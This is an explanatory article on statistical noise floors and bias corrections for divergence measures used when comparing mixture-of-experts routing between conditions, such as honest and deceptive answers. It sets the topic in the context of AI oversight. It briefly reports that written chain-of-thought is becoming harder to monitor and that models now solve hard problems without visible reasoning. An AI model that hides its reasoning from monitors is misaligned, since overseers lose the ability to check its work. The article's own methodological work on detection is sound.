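# Finite-sample errors when comparing a language model's internal activations between behavioral conditions

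## What is measured inside a model, and how two conditions are compared

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To study how it produces its output, researchers often record its internal activity under two conditions, such as honest and deceptive answers, and calculate how much the recordings differ. The result contains a finite-sample error because the recordings cover a limited amount of text. Two samples of text differ somewhat even when they come from the same condition, so the usual measures are above zero even when the conditions do not differ. The size of this error depends on how researchers turn the recordings into counts and which formula they apply to those counts.

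Such comparisons matter more for AI safety than they used to, because the main alternative, reading the reasoning a model writes out on its way to an answer, is becoming less reliable. Much oversight of AI systems depends on that written reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening. For instance, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested could only manage problems that would take about 6. Wang, Low and colleagues of OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), expect written reasoning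 to become less informative as models grow more capable, and mention a model's actions and internal activations as other things to monitor.

### From text to counts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers using the surrounding text. The values a layer computes for a token are its activations. Activations change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

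In a conventional ("dense") model, every part of a layer works on every token. A mixture-of-experts model has layers that contain many smaller networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any one token. The openly released model OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer and uses 8 per token (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*). A small component called the router selects the experts. It multiplies the token's activations by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The k experts with the highest probabilities (here, k is 8) process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighting each by its router probability.

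Routing is easy to count because an expert either processes a token or does not. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, defines a routing event as the activation of one expert, for one token, at one layer. Dividing each expert's event count in a layer by the layer's total gives a list of frequencies that sum to one. OLMoE has 16 such layers, and each token produces eight events per layer, or 128 in all. Avinash had the model generate 32 tokens per prompt, which yields 256 events per layer, or an average of four per expert. That is little data for estimating 64 separate frequencies, and it is less informative than 256 independent events would be, because each token contributes eight events and neighboring tokens share a context.

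Dense models need an extra step, such as grouping similar activations into clusters and counting the tokens in each, or decomposing the activations into features and counting how often each feature is active. Either way, each condition has a list of K counts, one per category, that add up to n events. The invented example below has K = 3 experts, one expert per token, and n = 20 tokens in each condition.

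| Expert | Honest answers | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The frequencies are P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the honest answers and Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for the deceptive ones.

### Entropy and divergence

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its categories:

H(P) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when every event falls in one category and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K categories are equally frequent. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. The honest answers have an entropy of 0.898 nats and the deceptive ones 1.089 nats, which is close to the three-category maximum of ln 3 = 1.099 nats.

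The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), is the average, over events drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. It is awkward to use because it changes when P and Q are swapped (in the example, KL(P‖Q) is 0.133 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.167) and because it becomes infinite if any category has events in the first condition and none in the second. The latter easily happens with 64 experts and a few hundred events.

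The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the calculation takes three lines:

KL(P‖M) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.10939 + 0 − 0.06931 = 0.04008

KL(Q‖M) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) = −0.08926 + 0 + 0.12164 = 0.03238

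JSD(P, Q) = ½ (0.04008 + 0.03238) = 0.03623 nats

Expert B contributes nothing because both conditions use it equally often. The JSD ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to ln 2 = 0.693, for conditions that share no expert. It also equals the entropy of M minus the average entropy of P and Q (1.02965 − 0.99342), so any error in the entropy estimates carries over directly to the JSD. If a token is equally likely to come from either condition, the JSD is the amount of information its expert provides about which one it came from. The value here, 0.036, is very little information compared with the maximum of 0.693.

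Published values are not always on this scale, so different values can describe the same counts. *RA-MoE* (2026) uses base-2 logarithms and *Same-Expert Iteration Improves a Translation MoE Where Expert Communication Does Not* (2026) divides by ln 2, both of which turn 0.036 into 0.052. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi, 2026) reports the square root, here 0.19, because it satisfies the mathematical requirements for a distance. *RA-MoE* also has a normalized version, which divides the JSD by the difference between the maximum entropy and the average entropy of the two distributions and gives 0.34 for the example.

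### Estimates, p-values and effect sizes

The formulas above use true probabilities, which are the frequencies that an unlimited amount of text would give. Using observed frequencies instead gives a plug-in estimate, such as the 0.036 above. A plug-in JSD is never negative, and it is zero only when the two lists of frequencies match exactly. So if the conditions do not truly differ, chance can only raise the estimate above the true value of zero. The average estimate in that case is the noise floor.

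Judging an observed value requires the null distribution, which is the whole spread of values the measure takes when there is no difference between the conditions. The p-value is the share of that distribution at or above the observed value. In the example, randomly reassigning the labels "honest" and "deceptive" among the forty tokens produces a JSD of 0.036 or more about 27 percent of the time, so the p-value is about 0.27. This is no evidence of a difference, even though the deceptive answers used expert C three times as often.

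P-values also depend on the amount of data, so with enough data even a tiny difference can have a very small p-value. An effect size measures how large the difference is. A common choice is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or, for paired measurements, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed the active expert with the largest router weight at 200 token positions in OLMoE's last layer, then separately removed the one with the smallest, and compared how much each removal worsened the model's predictions. The p-value was 0.0013, but d was only 0.23. The same d from 20 positions would have given a p-value of about 0.3.

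### Pooled and per-token divergence

Papers use "routing divergence" and similar phrases for quantities that behave quite differently. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) pools all the tokens in each language, records how often each expert processes a token, and then computes one JSD per layer between two languages. The counting error described above applies to this pooled JSD. Between two samples from the same condition, it shrinks toward zero as the amount of text grows.

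The alternative is to pair the tokens of two texts, take the JSD between the router's full probability distributions at each pair, and average the results. This average has no counting error, because the router computes those probabilities exactly. But it stays above zero for any two different texts, however many tokens it includes, because different words in different contexts receive different router probabilities.

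Pooled and per-token JSD can differ widely even with only two tokens. Suppose that in one condition the router sends the first token to expert A and the second to expert B, each with probability 1, and that in the other condition the assignments are swapped. Each condition uses each expert half the time, so the pooled JSD is zero, but the per-token JSD is ln 2, its maximum, at both positions. More generally, averaging router probabilities over the pairs before taking the JSD can lower the result but never raise it.

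Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, use a method between these two. They compare translations of the same sentences, but the tokens of a Bengali sentence do not line up with those of its English counterpart. They therefore average the router probabilities within each sentence, compute an entropy-normalized JSD for each translated pair, and average over the pairs. They considered averaging discrete activation counts instead, but found that these gave sharper distributions with higher variance.

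The per-token version needs to be compared with its value for texts from the same condition, or at least for arbitrary pairs of texts, because zero is the wrong benchmark. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured a divergence of 0.10 between harmful and benign prompts with matched topic and structure, and 0.23 to 0.24 between randomly paired prompts. Without the second measurement, the 0.10 might be mistaken for an effect of harmfulness.

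In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) took about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, sometimes with the same meaning and sometimes with different ones, and counted how many experts the two uses had in common. The pairs with the same meaning are the control, since they show how much routing shifts when only the surrounding sentence changes. Olson and colleagues also corrected for the overlap expected by chance. Two random selections share an average of 0.25 experts (3 percent of the selection) in DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256, and 0.5 experts (25 percent) in Mixtral-8x7B, which selects 2 of 8. After this correction, overlap was still lower when the meanings differed, in every model they tried.

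### Noise, confound and cause

The null distribution shows how large a difference between two conditions sampling noise alone would produce. Sometimes the observed difference is clearly larger. Gopinath and colleagues trained a small English-German model and tested whether its router treats lexical, grammatical and syntactic words differently. They measured mutual information, which equals the JSD for two conditions of equal size. In the layer with the strongest effect, it was 0.115, compared with an average of 0.0003 after they shuffled the labels, so noise does not explain the effect. However, an untrained router in the same layer reached 0.027, roughly a quarter of the effect, so some of the difference between these kinds of words exists before the router has learned anything.

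A real difference in routing may still have a cause other than the behavior. Deceptive answers may be longer than honest ones, or use different words, and either would change the routing. Such a property is a confound, and collecting more text makes the estimate of the difference more precise without removing the confound. Bandarkar and colleagues faced this problem when they found that models perform better in languages whose routing resembles that of English. Related languages also have similar routing, so the pattern might have reflected how closely each language is related to English. They repeated the analysis with Chinese, French and other reference languages, found very similar though slightly weaker patterns, and concluded that relatedness explains only a small part of the result.

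Neither check shows that the difference affects what the model does. Researchers have to intervene to show that it does. Chen and colleagues identified experts used mainly for one language and blocked them. On a test of mathematical reasoning, blocking the Swahili experts in the early layers cut accuracy in Swahili from 54.8 to 6.8 percent. Blocking the English experts lowered English accuracy by less than a point, although English and Chinese have the most such experts. In the middle layers, blocking a language's own experts lowered average accuracy only from 84.5 to 83.6 percent.

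Engmann and colleagues ran a finer test and got a more negative result. They tested whether four routing and activation statistics, including how often an expert is active, predict the damage from removing that expert at a single token. Across three models and five layers in each, none did so reliably after they corrected for the number of tests. With 200 positions per test, the study could have missed small effects, and removing one expert at one token is a much milder intervention than blocking a whole group throughout a text. They also found redundancy in the early and middle layers of OLMoE that they tested, where removing seven of a token's eight experts raised the prediction loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. Two conditions could therefore use clearly different experts in those layers with little effect on the output.

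## Two identical conditions that appear to differ

Comparing two identical conditions shows how large the counting error can be, because the true difference is zero. Suppose a router sends 1/64 of events to each of its 64 experts in both honest and deceptive answers. If a researcher records 200 independent events in each condition, the plug-in JSD averages about 0.09 nats and almost never falls below 0.05. The JSD in the three-expert example above was only 0.036.

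A short formula predicts this noise floor from the number of categories and the number of events:

average JSD with no difference ≈ (K − 1)/(4n)

For 64 experts and 200 events it gives 63/800 = 0.079 nats (0.114 bits), somewhat below the exact average of 0.090.

### Why observed frequencies are too uneven

Each expert receives 3.1 of the 200 events on average, with a standard deviation of 1.75. In a typical sample, about three of the 64 experts receive no events and the busiest receives eight, so its estimated share is 4 percent when its true share is 1.6 percent. The second condition also has experts with unusually few or many events, but they are different experts. The JSD adds up these mismatches, which cannot cancel because no expert's contribution is negative.

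Neuroscientists face the same problem when they measure how much a neuron's response reveals about a stimulus. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, simulate two stimuli with 40 trials each. Every response is equally likely under both stimuli, yet in their sample a large response seems to indicate the first one. They also point out that averaging over many similar neurons does not remove the bias. Similarly, averaging the JSD over 16 layers with independent errors cuts the standard deviation to a quarter but leaves the floor unchanged.

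### From the entropy error to the floor

Unevenness lowers entropy, so the plug-in entropy is too low on average. To find out by how much, write p for an expert's true frequency and p̂ for its observed frequency, and expand its entropy term around p:

−p̂ ln p̂ ≈ −p ln p − (1 + ln p)(p̂ − p) − (p̂ − p)²/(2p)

The middle term averages to zero, because p̂ is equally far above and below p on average. The last term does not, because a square is never negative. With n independent events the average of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/n, so the last term averages −(1 − p)/(2n). Adding this up over all K experts, whose frequencies sum to one, gives

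entropy bias ≈ −(K − 1)/(2n)

This result dates to Miller (1955). In the example, the bias is −63/400 = −0.158 nats, so the estimated entropy is about 4.00 nats on average, below the true value of ln 64 = 4.16.

The JSD equals the entropy of the midpoint distribution M minus the average entropy of P and Q. P and Q each rest on n events and have the bias above. M combines both samples, so it rests on 2n events and has only half the bias. The errors therefore do not cancel in the subtraction:

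JSD bias ≈ −(K − 1)/(4n) + (K − 1)/(2n) = (K − 1)/(4n)

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) gives the bias in estimated mutual information as (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2N) for two variables with r and s possible values, observed together N times. Setting r = K experts, s = 2 conditions and N = 2n events again gives (K − 1)/(4n).

The formula does not contain the true frequencies, so the floor is about the same for a router that uses some experts more than others as for a perfectly balanced one, as long as every expert receives enough events.

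Finite sampling adds a similar amount of bias when the conditions do differ, so if the true difference is small, most of the measured difference can be error. Bâ gives the example of an invented car insurance portfolio with three age classes and four classes of claim. The true mutual information between age and claims is 0.0097 nats, and with 100 policyholders the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times as much.

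Because the two distributions are the same, no number of events is enough to tell honest from deceptive answers. Mistaking the floor for a real difference would suggest otherwise. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* how many independent events are enough to tell which of two known distributions produced them. For an error rate of at most 5 percent, the number needed is at most ln(20) divided by the true JSD in nats. If the 0.079 were real, 39 events would be enough.

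### How far single results stray

The floor is only the average of the null distribution, and a p-value requires the rest of it. For counts in categories, statisticians have long used the G-test, which compares each observed count O with the count E expected if the conditions did not differ:

G = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)

For two conditions with n events each, G is exactly 4n times the plug-in JSD in nats. When the conditions do not differ and the counts are large, G follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which has mean K − 1 and variance 2(K − 1). Dividing the mean by 4n gives the floor, (K − 1)/(4n). In the example, the plug-in JSD has a standard deviation of √126/800 = 0.014 and a 95th percentile of 82.5/800 = 0.103.

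*Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) derives the same distribution for banks that monitor whether their credit data have shifted. In 10,000 simulated pairs of samples over ten categories, the average JSD was 0.0023, as the theory predicts.

The bias does not harm the test, because the chi-square distribution already includes it. Bâ shows that subtracting the floor from the estimate does not change the decision, since the cutoff has to fall by the same amount. A correction does matter when estimating the size of the difference, and there are better estimators for this than simple subtraction.

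### Too few events per expert

Both the formula and the chi-square distribution assume that no category is nearly empty. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected events per category in each sample, or ten to be cautious. When there are fewer, they recommend merging categories or using a permutation test. The running example has 3.1 events per expert, so it doesn't meet the minimum of five.

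When all K experts are used equally, the average can also be calculated exactly. The average plug-in entropy of n events is ln n minus the average of ln(1 + B), where B is the number of the other n − 1 events that land on the same expert as a given event. B follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/K. Calculating the average entropy for samples of n and 2n events gives the exact floor. The table gives the formula's result first and the exact average second, in nats.

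| Experts (K) | n = 200 | n = 2,000 | n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0088 / 0.0089 | 0.00088 / 0.00088 | 0.000088 / 0.000088 |
| 64 | 0.079 / 0.090 | 0.0079 / 0.0079 | 0.00079 / 0.00079 |
| 256 | 0.319 / 0.342 | 0.032 / 0.033 | 0.0032 / 0.0032 |
| 512 | 0.639 / 0.478 | 0.064 / 0.071 | 0.0064 / 0.0064 |

The formula gives too low a value when there are a few events per expert. With 512 experts and 200 events it gives 0.64, which is far above the exact average of 0.478 and close to the ceiling of 0.693. With 600 experts it would give 0.75, which is impossible because it exceeds the ceiling. Even the exact average makes two identical conditions appear very different, since it is more than two thirds of the value for conditions that share no experts.

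The chi-square approximation is less accurate for the significance test than for the average. For 64 experts and 200 events, the true standard deviation is about 0.016 and the true 95th percentile is about 0.118. Using the chi-square cutoff of 0.103 would therefore produce a "significant" difference in roughly one in five comparisons of identical conditions, instead of the intended one in twenty. Karasan and Hekimoğlu found a smaller error in the other direction, with the JSD test rejecting identical distributions in 3.4 to 4.7 percent of their simulations. They prefer the test for small samples partly for this reason, but that advice does not apply to 64 experts with three events each.

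The number of events per category mainly determines whether a sample is large enough. In a simulation with 256 possible responses, Ince and colleagues found that the bias became negligible at about 8,192 trials per stimulus, or 32 per possible response. With 64 experts, the same ratio gives about 2,000 events in each condition and a floor of 0.008. Whether that floor is negligible depends on the size of the difference under study.

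More data reduces the bias more slowly when larger samples keep adding new rare categories. This happens with words, which have a long tail of rare types, but not with a layer's experts, whose number is fixed. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) shows that for such long-tailed data, the bias shrinks in proportion to the number of distinct symbols seen divided by the sample size. If the frequency of the r-th most common symbol falls off as r to the power −1.5, ten times as much text reduces the bias only by a factor of about 2.2.

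### Unequal answer lengths

Deceptive answers may be shorter than honest ones, and then the two samples have different sizes, n₁ and n₂. Repeating the derivation with a separate variance for each sample gives

average JSD with no difference ≈ (K − 1)/8 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The floor depends mostly on the size of the smaller sample. With 64 experts and 1,000 events in each condition, the floor is 0.016. If the same 2,000 events are split into 250 and 1,750, it rises to 0.036. Collecting more of the longer answers hardly helps, because even unlimited text in one condition only halves the floor of two equal samples. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) has a similar formula for comparing texts, with one term for each text that grows with the text's vocabulary and shrinks with its length.

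Differences in answer length can therefore produce a false pattern across comparisons. Suppose a researcher compares honest and deceptive answers separately on two topics, and the answers yield 100 events per condition on the first topic and 400 on the second. The formula gives floors of 0.158 and 0.039, so deception would appear to change the routing four times as much on the first topic even if it had no effect on either. Length also affects entropy measured on its own. With 64 equally used experts, the average plug-in entropy is 3.79 nats for 100 events and 4.08 for 400, although the true value is 4.16 in both cases. The shorter answers would therefore appear to concentrate on fewer experts.

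Cutting all samples to the same number of events makes the floors equal but does not remove them. Another option is to weight each condition by its share of the events when computing the midpoint, which turns the JSD into the mutual information between expert and condition. Its floor, (K − 1)/(2(n₁ + n₂)), depends only on the total number of events, so it stays at 0.016 for the 250 and 1,750 events. But the weights also lower the largest possible value, from 0.693 nats with equal weights to 0.377 nats with this split, so values from differently split samples are still not comparable.

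### Square roots and small constants

Taking the square root of the JSD makes the floor look much larger. In the running example, 0.079 becomes 0.28, on a scale with a maximum of 0.83. The square root also falls more slowly as the data grow. *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance* (2022) compares pairs of random signals from the same source and finds that the distance is inversely proportional to the square root of their length, so a hundred times as much data lowers it only tenfold, from 0.28 to 0.028.

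Mixing up the two scales can make a real effect look like noise. Gopinath and colleagues report distances between 0.079 and 0.122 for their three kinds of words. These are square roots of JSDs, so the smallest corresponds to a JSD of only 0.006, even though its value matches the running example's floor, a JSD of 0.079. Their model has 8 experts and they had about 4,000 test words of each kind, so even simple counting would give a floor near 0.0004 in JSD, or 0.02 as a distance. Noise therefore accounts for little of what they found.

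Some researchers add a tiny constant to every frequency so that no logarithm is infinite. The JSD does not need this, and the constant does not correct the sampling error. In the running example, adding 10⁻¹² changes the JSD's floor by less than 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, note that the plug-in KL divergence has an infinite bias because a category may be empty by chance. Adding the same constant, 10⁻¹², makes the estimate finite, but its value then depends on an arbitrary choice of constant. In the running example, experts that are empty in the second sample would contribute about 1.0 nat on average with 10⁻¹² and about 0.4 with 10⁻⁶. Bu and colleagues instead add a constant of roughly one event to each count in the second sample. This keeps the estimate finite, but its error becomes small only when the samples are much larger than the number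 of categories.

A constant that large would also lower the JSD floor. Adding one event to every expert in both conditions pulls all the frequencies toward 1/64 and reduces the floor from about 0.08 to 0.045. But it shrinks small real differences by about the same factor, so they are no easier to detect.

### Dividing by the entropy gap

The normalized JSD divides by the gap between ln K and the average entropy. The purpose is to make layers comparable when some spread their events more evenly than others. For a perfectly balanced router, though, the true gap is zero, and everything in the denominator is sampling error:

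ln K − average entropy ≈ (K − 1)/(2n)

When the conditions do not differ, the JSD in the numerator is (K − 1)/(4n). The numerator and denominator shrink at the same rate as the data grow, so their ratio stays near one half instead of approaching zero. For 64 experts, the ratio is 0.53 with 200 events and 0.50 with 2,000. A researcher could easily mistake 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a strong effect.

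Real routers are rarely perfectly balanced, and as the number of events grows, the true gap between their entropy and the maximum comes to make up most of the denominator. If that gap is 0.05 nats, the normalized floor is about 0.38 with 200 events, 0.12 with 2,000 and 0.015 with 20,000. The floor is thus highest in the most balanced layers, so the normalization can itself create differences between layers.

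*RA-MoE* uses this normalization to compare English answers with answers in other languages. Like Bandarkar and colleagues, it averages router probabilities within each text and then averages the normalized JSD over pairs of texts. Because it starts from probabilities rather than counts, the formula (K − 1)/(4n) does not give its noise floor.

The argument about the ratio partly carries over. Average router probabilities also vary between sets of tokens, and this variation enters the numerator and the denominator in the same proportion as before. If the router were perfectly balanced in the long run and the two answers were independent, the ratio would again be about one half. In *RA-MoE*, the paired answers are not independent because they address the same problem. The router is not balanced either. In one model, it gives 18 percent of its weight to eight mathematics experts out of 64, when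 an even split would give them 12.5 percent. The paper's values probably contain some sampling error of unknown size, and averaging over pairs does not remove it. Comparing two English answers to the same problem would give a usable baseline.

Averaged probabilities usually give a lower mutual information by chance than counts do, because a probability varies less than a yes-or-no choice. In the study by Gopinath and colleagues, which used 8 experts, three kinds of words and 12,000 test words, counting one expert per word would give a mutual information of about 0.0006 by chance. After they shuffled the labels, their probability-based values averaged between 0.0001 and 0.0004, depending on the layer.

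### Several experts per token

So far we have treated each event as an independent draw, but a router that selects k experts for a token cannot select the same expert twice. The counts therefore vary slightly less than they would under independent draws.

Suppose there are T independent tokens and the router uses all K experts equally often. Each token then selects a given expert with probability k/K, and the variance of that expert's frequency is

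(1/K)(1 − k/K)/(kT)

For kT independent events the second factor would be 1 − 1/K. Putting the smaller variance into the entropy expansion gives a bias of −(K − k)/(2kT), and the JSD floor becomes

average JSD with no difference ≈ (K − k)/(4kT)

The formula gives the original floor when k = 1. It gives zero when k = K, because every token then uses every expert and the counts cannot vary. It also holds when experts are used unequally, because the individual frequencies drop out of the sum as before.

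OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, so 25 tokens produce 200 events. The floor is 56/800 = 0.070, a modest correction to the 0.079 for independent events. The formula can be rewritten as (K/k − 1)/(4T), so the floor depends only on the number of tokens, T, and the ratio of available to selected experts, K/k. Of the four models that Bandarkar and colleagues studied, OLMoE (8 of 64), GPT-OSS-20B (4 of 32) and Phi-3.5-MoE (2 of 16) all have a ratio of 8, which gives a floor of 0.0175 with 100 tokens per condition. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128, which gives a floor of 0.0375 with the same number of tokens. Identical conditions would therefore seem to differ about twice as much in Qwen3 as in the other three models.

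Avinash recorded 32 tokens per prompt in OLMoE. For that sample size, the formula gives an apparent difference of 0.055 nats between two prompts with the same true routing. The actual difference due to sampling error is probably larger, because neighboring tokens are not independent.

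## Spike trains and grammatical gender: correcting the estimate

Neuroscientists encountered the counting error long before anyone counted experts. A nerve cell signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and the series it fires in response to a stimulus is a spike train. To measure how much a cell's firing reveals about what an animal sees or feels, an experimenter presents each of several stimuli many times, sorts the spike trains into categories, and calculates the mutual information between stimulus and category. With two stimuli shown equally often, this equals the JSD between the response frequencies for each stimulus. Each trial corresponds to a routing event, and each response category to an expert.

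Recordings from living mammals yield few trials, but spike trains have many possible patterns. Golomb, Hertz and colleagues (1997), in *How Well Can We Estimate the Information Carried in Neuronal Responses*, explain intuitively why this makes the information estimate too high. The estimate would be zero only if the responses fell evenly across the categories, which cannot happen when there are more categories than trials. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, describe the extreme case, in which the experimenter uses exact continuous measurements instead of categories. No two responses are then identical, so every response identifies its stimulus and the calculated information reaches its maximum. The raw activations of a dense model would cause the same problem. Tokens in different contexts almost never have identical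 activations, so the JSD would be close to ln 2 for any two texts.

The error also distorts comparisons between ways of describing a response. Suppose an experimenter divides a spike train into eight short intervals, each with or without a spike. There are 256 possible patterns but only nine possible spike counts. With two stimuli and 1,000 trials of each, the first-order formula gives a bias of 0.064 nats for the patterns and 0.002 for the counts. The timing of the spikes would therefore seem to carry 0.062 nats of extra information even if it carried none. Ince and colleagues warn against this mistake. Researchers could make it with a router by counting combinations of experts, since OLMoE can choose 4.4 billion sets of eight from its 64 experts.

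### Subtracting the expected error

In 1995 Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated the bias for neuronal data and proposed subtracting it. When the responses are already in categories, the main term is the one Miller had published 40 years earlier. The correction based on it, usually called Miller-Madow, adds the expected shortfall back to each plug-in entropy:

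corrected entropy = plug-in entropy + (K − 1)/(2n)

For the JSD, this amounts to subtracting the noise floor:

corrected JSD = plug-in JSD − (K − 1)/(4n)

In the example with three experts and 20 events per condition, the correction reduces the JSD from 0.036 to 0.011. For two identical conditions with 64 experts, it reduces the average JSD from 0.0904 to 0.0116 nats with 200 events per condition, and from 0.0079 to 0.00007 nats with 2,000. More bias remains in the smaller sample because the formula underestimates the bias when experts have few events.

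### Counting the categories that can occur

Miller-Madow requires a value for K, and the number of experts in the layer may be the wrong one. If half of the 64 experts never process a token in either condition, the true floor is about 0.04, and subtracting 0.079 produces an average of about −0.04. Panzeri and Treves therefore count only categories with a nonzero probability. For two conditions with n events each, their formula becomes

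JSD bias ≈ (R_P + R_Q − R_M − 1)/(4n)

Here R_P and R_Q are the numbers of experts that can occur in each condition, and R_M is the number that can occur in at least one of them. If all K experts can occur in both, the result is (K − 1)/(4n) again. (The formula assumes that stimuli appear at random. Panzeri and Treves derive a slightly different one for experiments with a fixed number of trials per stimulus.)

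Counting the experts with at least one event underestimates how many can occur, because some receive no events by chance. In the 64-expert example, an average of 61.3 experts have events in each sample of 200, and 63.9 have events in the two samples together. Using these numbers in the formula gives a correction of 0.072 instead of 0.079 and leaves 0.018 nats.

Panzeri and Treves estimate the number in three steps:

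1. They assume that a certain number of categories can occur and use Bayes' rule to estimate the categories' probabilities from the data.
2. They calculate how many categories should then contain at least one response, given the number of trials.
3. They adjust the assumed number until this prediction matches the count they observed.

With equally used experts and 200 events, for instance, finding 61 occupied experts points to about 64 possible ones.

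They tested the correction on simulated neurons with 16 stimuli and 16 response categories, many of which could not occur under some stimuli. The uncorrected estimate of information needed 256 trials per stimulus before its bias fell to a few percent of the true value, while the corrected estimate needed only about 16. Corrections that assumed all 16 categories could occur, or that counted only the categories observed, were not much better than no correction.

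Golomb and colleagues repeated the test with a model of cells that relay signals from the eye to the cortex. They treated values from a million trials per stimulus as the truth, then tried to estimate them from 16 to 128 trials of each of 32 visual patterns. The correction was accurate when one number described each response. When three numbers described each response, the estimate of the extra information was within 0.05 to 0.1 bits of the truth, or about 10 percent of the total information.

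Panzeri and Treves recommend using about as many categories as there are trials per stimulus, because fewer would discard real information and more would make the correction unreliable. Researchers who cluster a dense model's activations face the same tradeoff. Using fewer clusters groups together tokens that the model processes differently, while using more raises the noise floor.

### Extrapolating from smaller samples

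Quadratic extrapolation estimates the bias from the data, without a count of categories. It assumes that the plug-in value depends on the sample size as

plug-in value = true value + a/n + b/n²

Ince and colleagues describe the procedure. The researcher calculates the plug-in value for the full data, for two halves and for four quarters, then averages the values within each size. This gives three equations for three unknowns, and their solution is

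true value ≈ (8/3) × full − 2 × halves + (1/3) × quarters

For 64 equally used experts, the plug-in JSD averages 0.0904 with 200 events, 0.1937 with 100 and 0.3400 with 50. Applied to these values, the formula gives −0.033, so extrapolation overcorrects. The quarter-size sample has less than one event per expert on average, and two terms cannot describe the bias at that size. When the full sample has 2,000 events, the result is within 0.0001 of zero.

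### Shuffling

Before Treves and Panzeri, some neuroscientists estimated the bias by shuffling. In a procedure Optican and colleagues proposed in 1991, the researcher pairs responses with stimuli at random, calculates the information in the shuffled data, and subtracts a fraction of it from the original value. Any information left after random pairing must come from limited sampling.

If two conditions do not differ, subtracting the average shuffled JSD is exactly right, because shuffled and original data then have the same average JSD. If the conditions do differ, this correction can subtract too much. Suppose honest answers use only 32 experts and deceptive answers use only the other 32. The plug-in JSD is ln 2 = 0.693 in every sample, which is the true value, so there is no bias to remove. Shuffling spreads both conditions over all 64 experts and produces a JSD of about 0.09. Subtracting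 that would reduce the estimate to 0.60.

Panzeri and Treves conclude that this subtraction is valid only for mutual information and simple categories, and only if every category can occur under every stimulus. They found the opposite error, an underestimate of the bias, when experimenters first smooth the responses by an amount that depends on the data, because shuffling can then increase the smoothing.

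*Tight data-robust bounds to mutual information combining shuffling and model selection techniques* (Montemurro, Senatore and Panzeri, 2007) describes a later method that shuffles trials within each stimulus to cancel most of the bias in estimates of the information carried by spike times. It works for responses with several parts, such as the spikes of eight neurons. Reordering each neuron's trials separately destroys the correlations between neurons but preserves each neuron's relation to the stimulus. Multiplying the neurons' separate response frequencies also removes the correlations. With unlimited data, both approaches give the same entropy, so adding their difference to the information estimate does not change its true value. With limited data, the shuffled entropy has nearly the same bias as the unshuffled entropy of the combined response, so the two errors mostly cancel.

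Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, recommend combining this method with one of the general corrections. They found the combined estimate unbiased even when there were only as many trials per stimulus as there were possible responses. In the simulation by Ince and colleagues with 256 possible responses, that meant 256 trials per stimulus instead of the 8,192 that the plug-in estimate needed. The method could help with combinations of experts, but not with counts of single experts, which have no parts to shuffle separately.

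### Other entropy estimators

Other estimators replace the plug-in formula. Grassberger's estimator replaces the logarithm of each count with a function that is more accurate on average for small counts. The James-Stein, or shrinkage, estimator mixes the observed frequencies with equal frequencies and gives the equal frequencies more weight when the data are noisy. The Chao-Shen estimator allows for categories that the sample missed. It first estimates the sample's coverage, which is the total probability of the categories seen. The estimate is one minus the share of events that are the only one in their category. Then it multiplies each frequency by the coverage and divides each category's contribution to the entropy by the probability that the category would appear in the sample.

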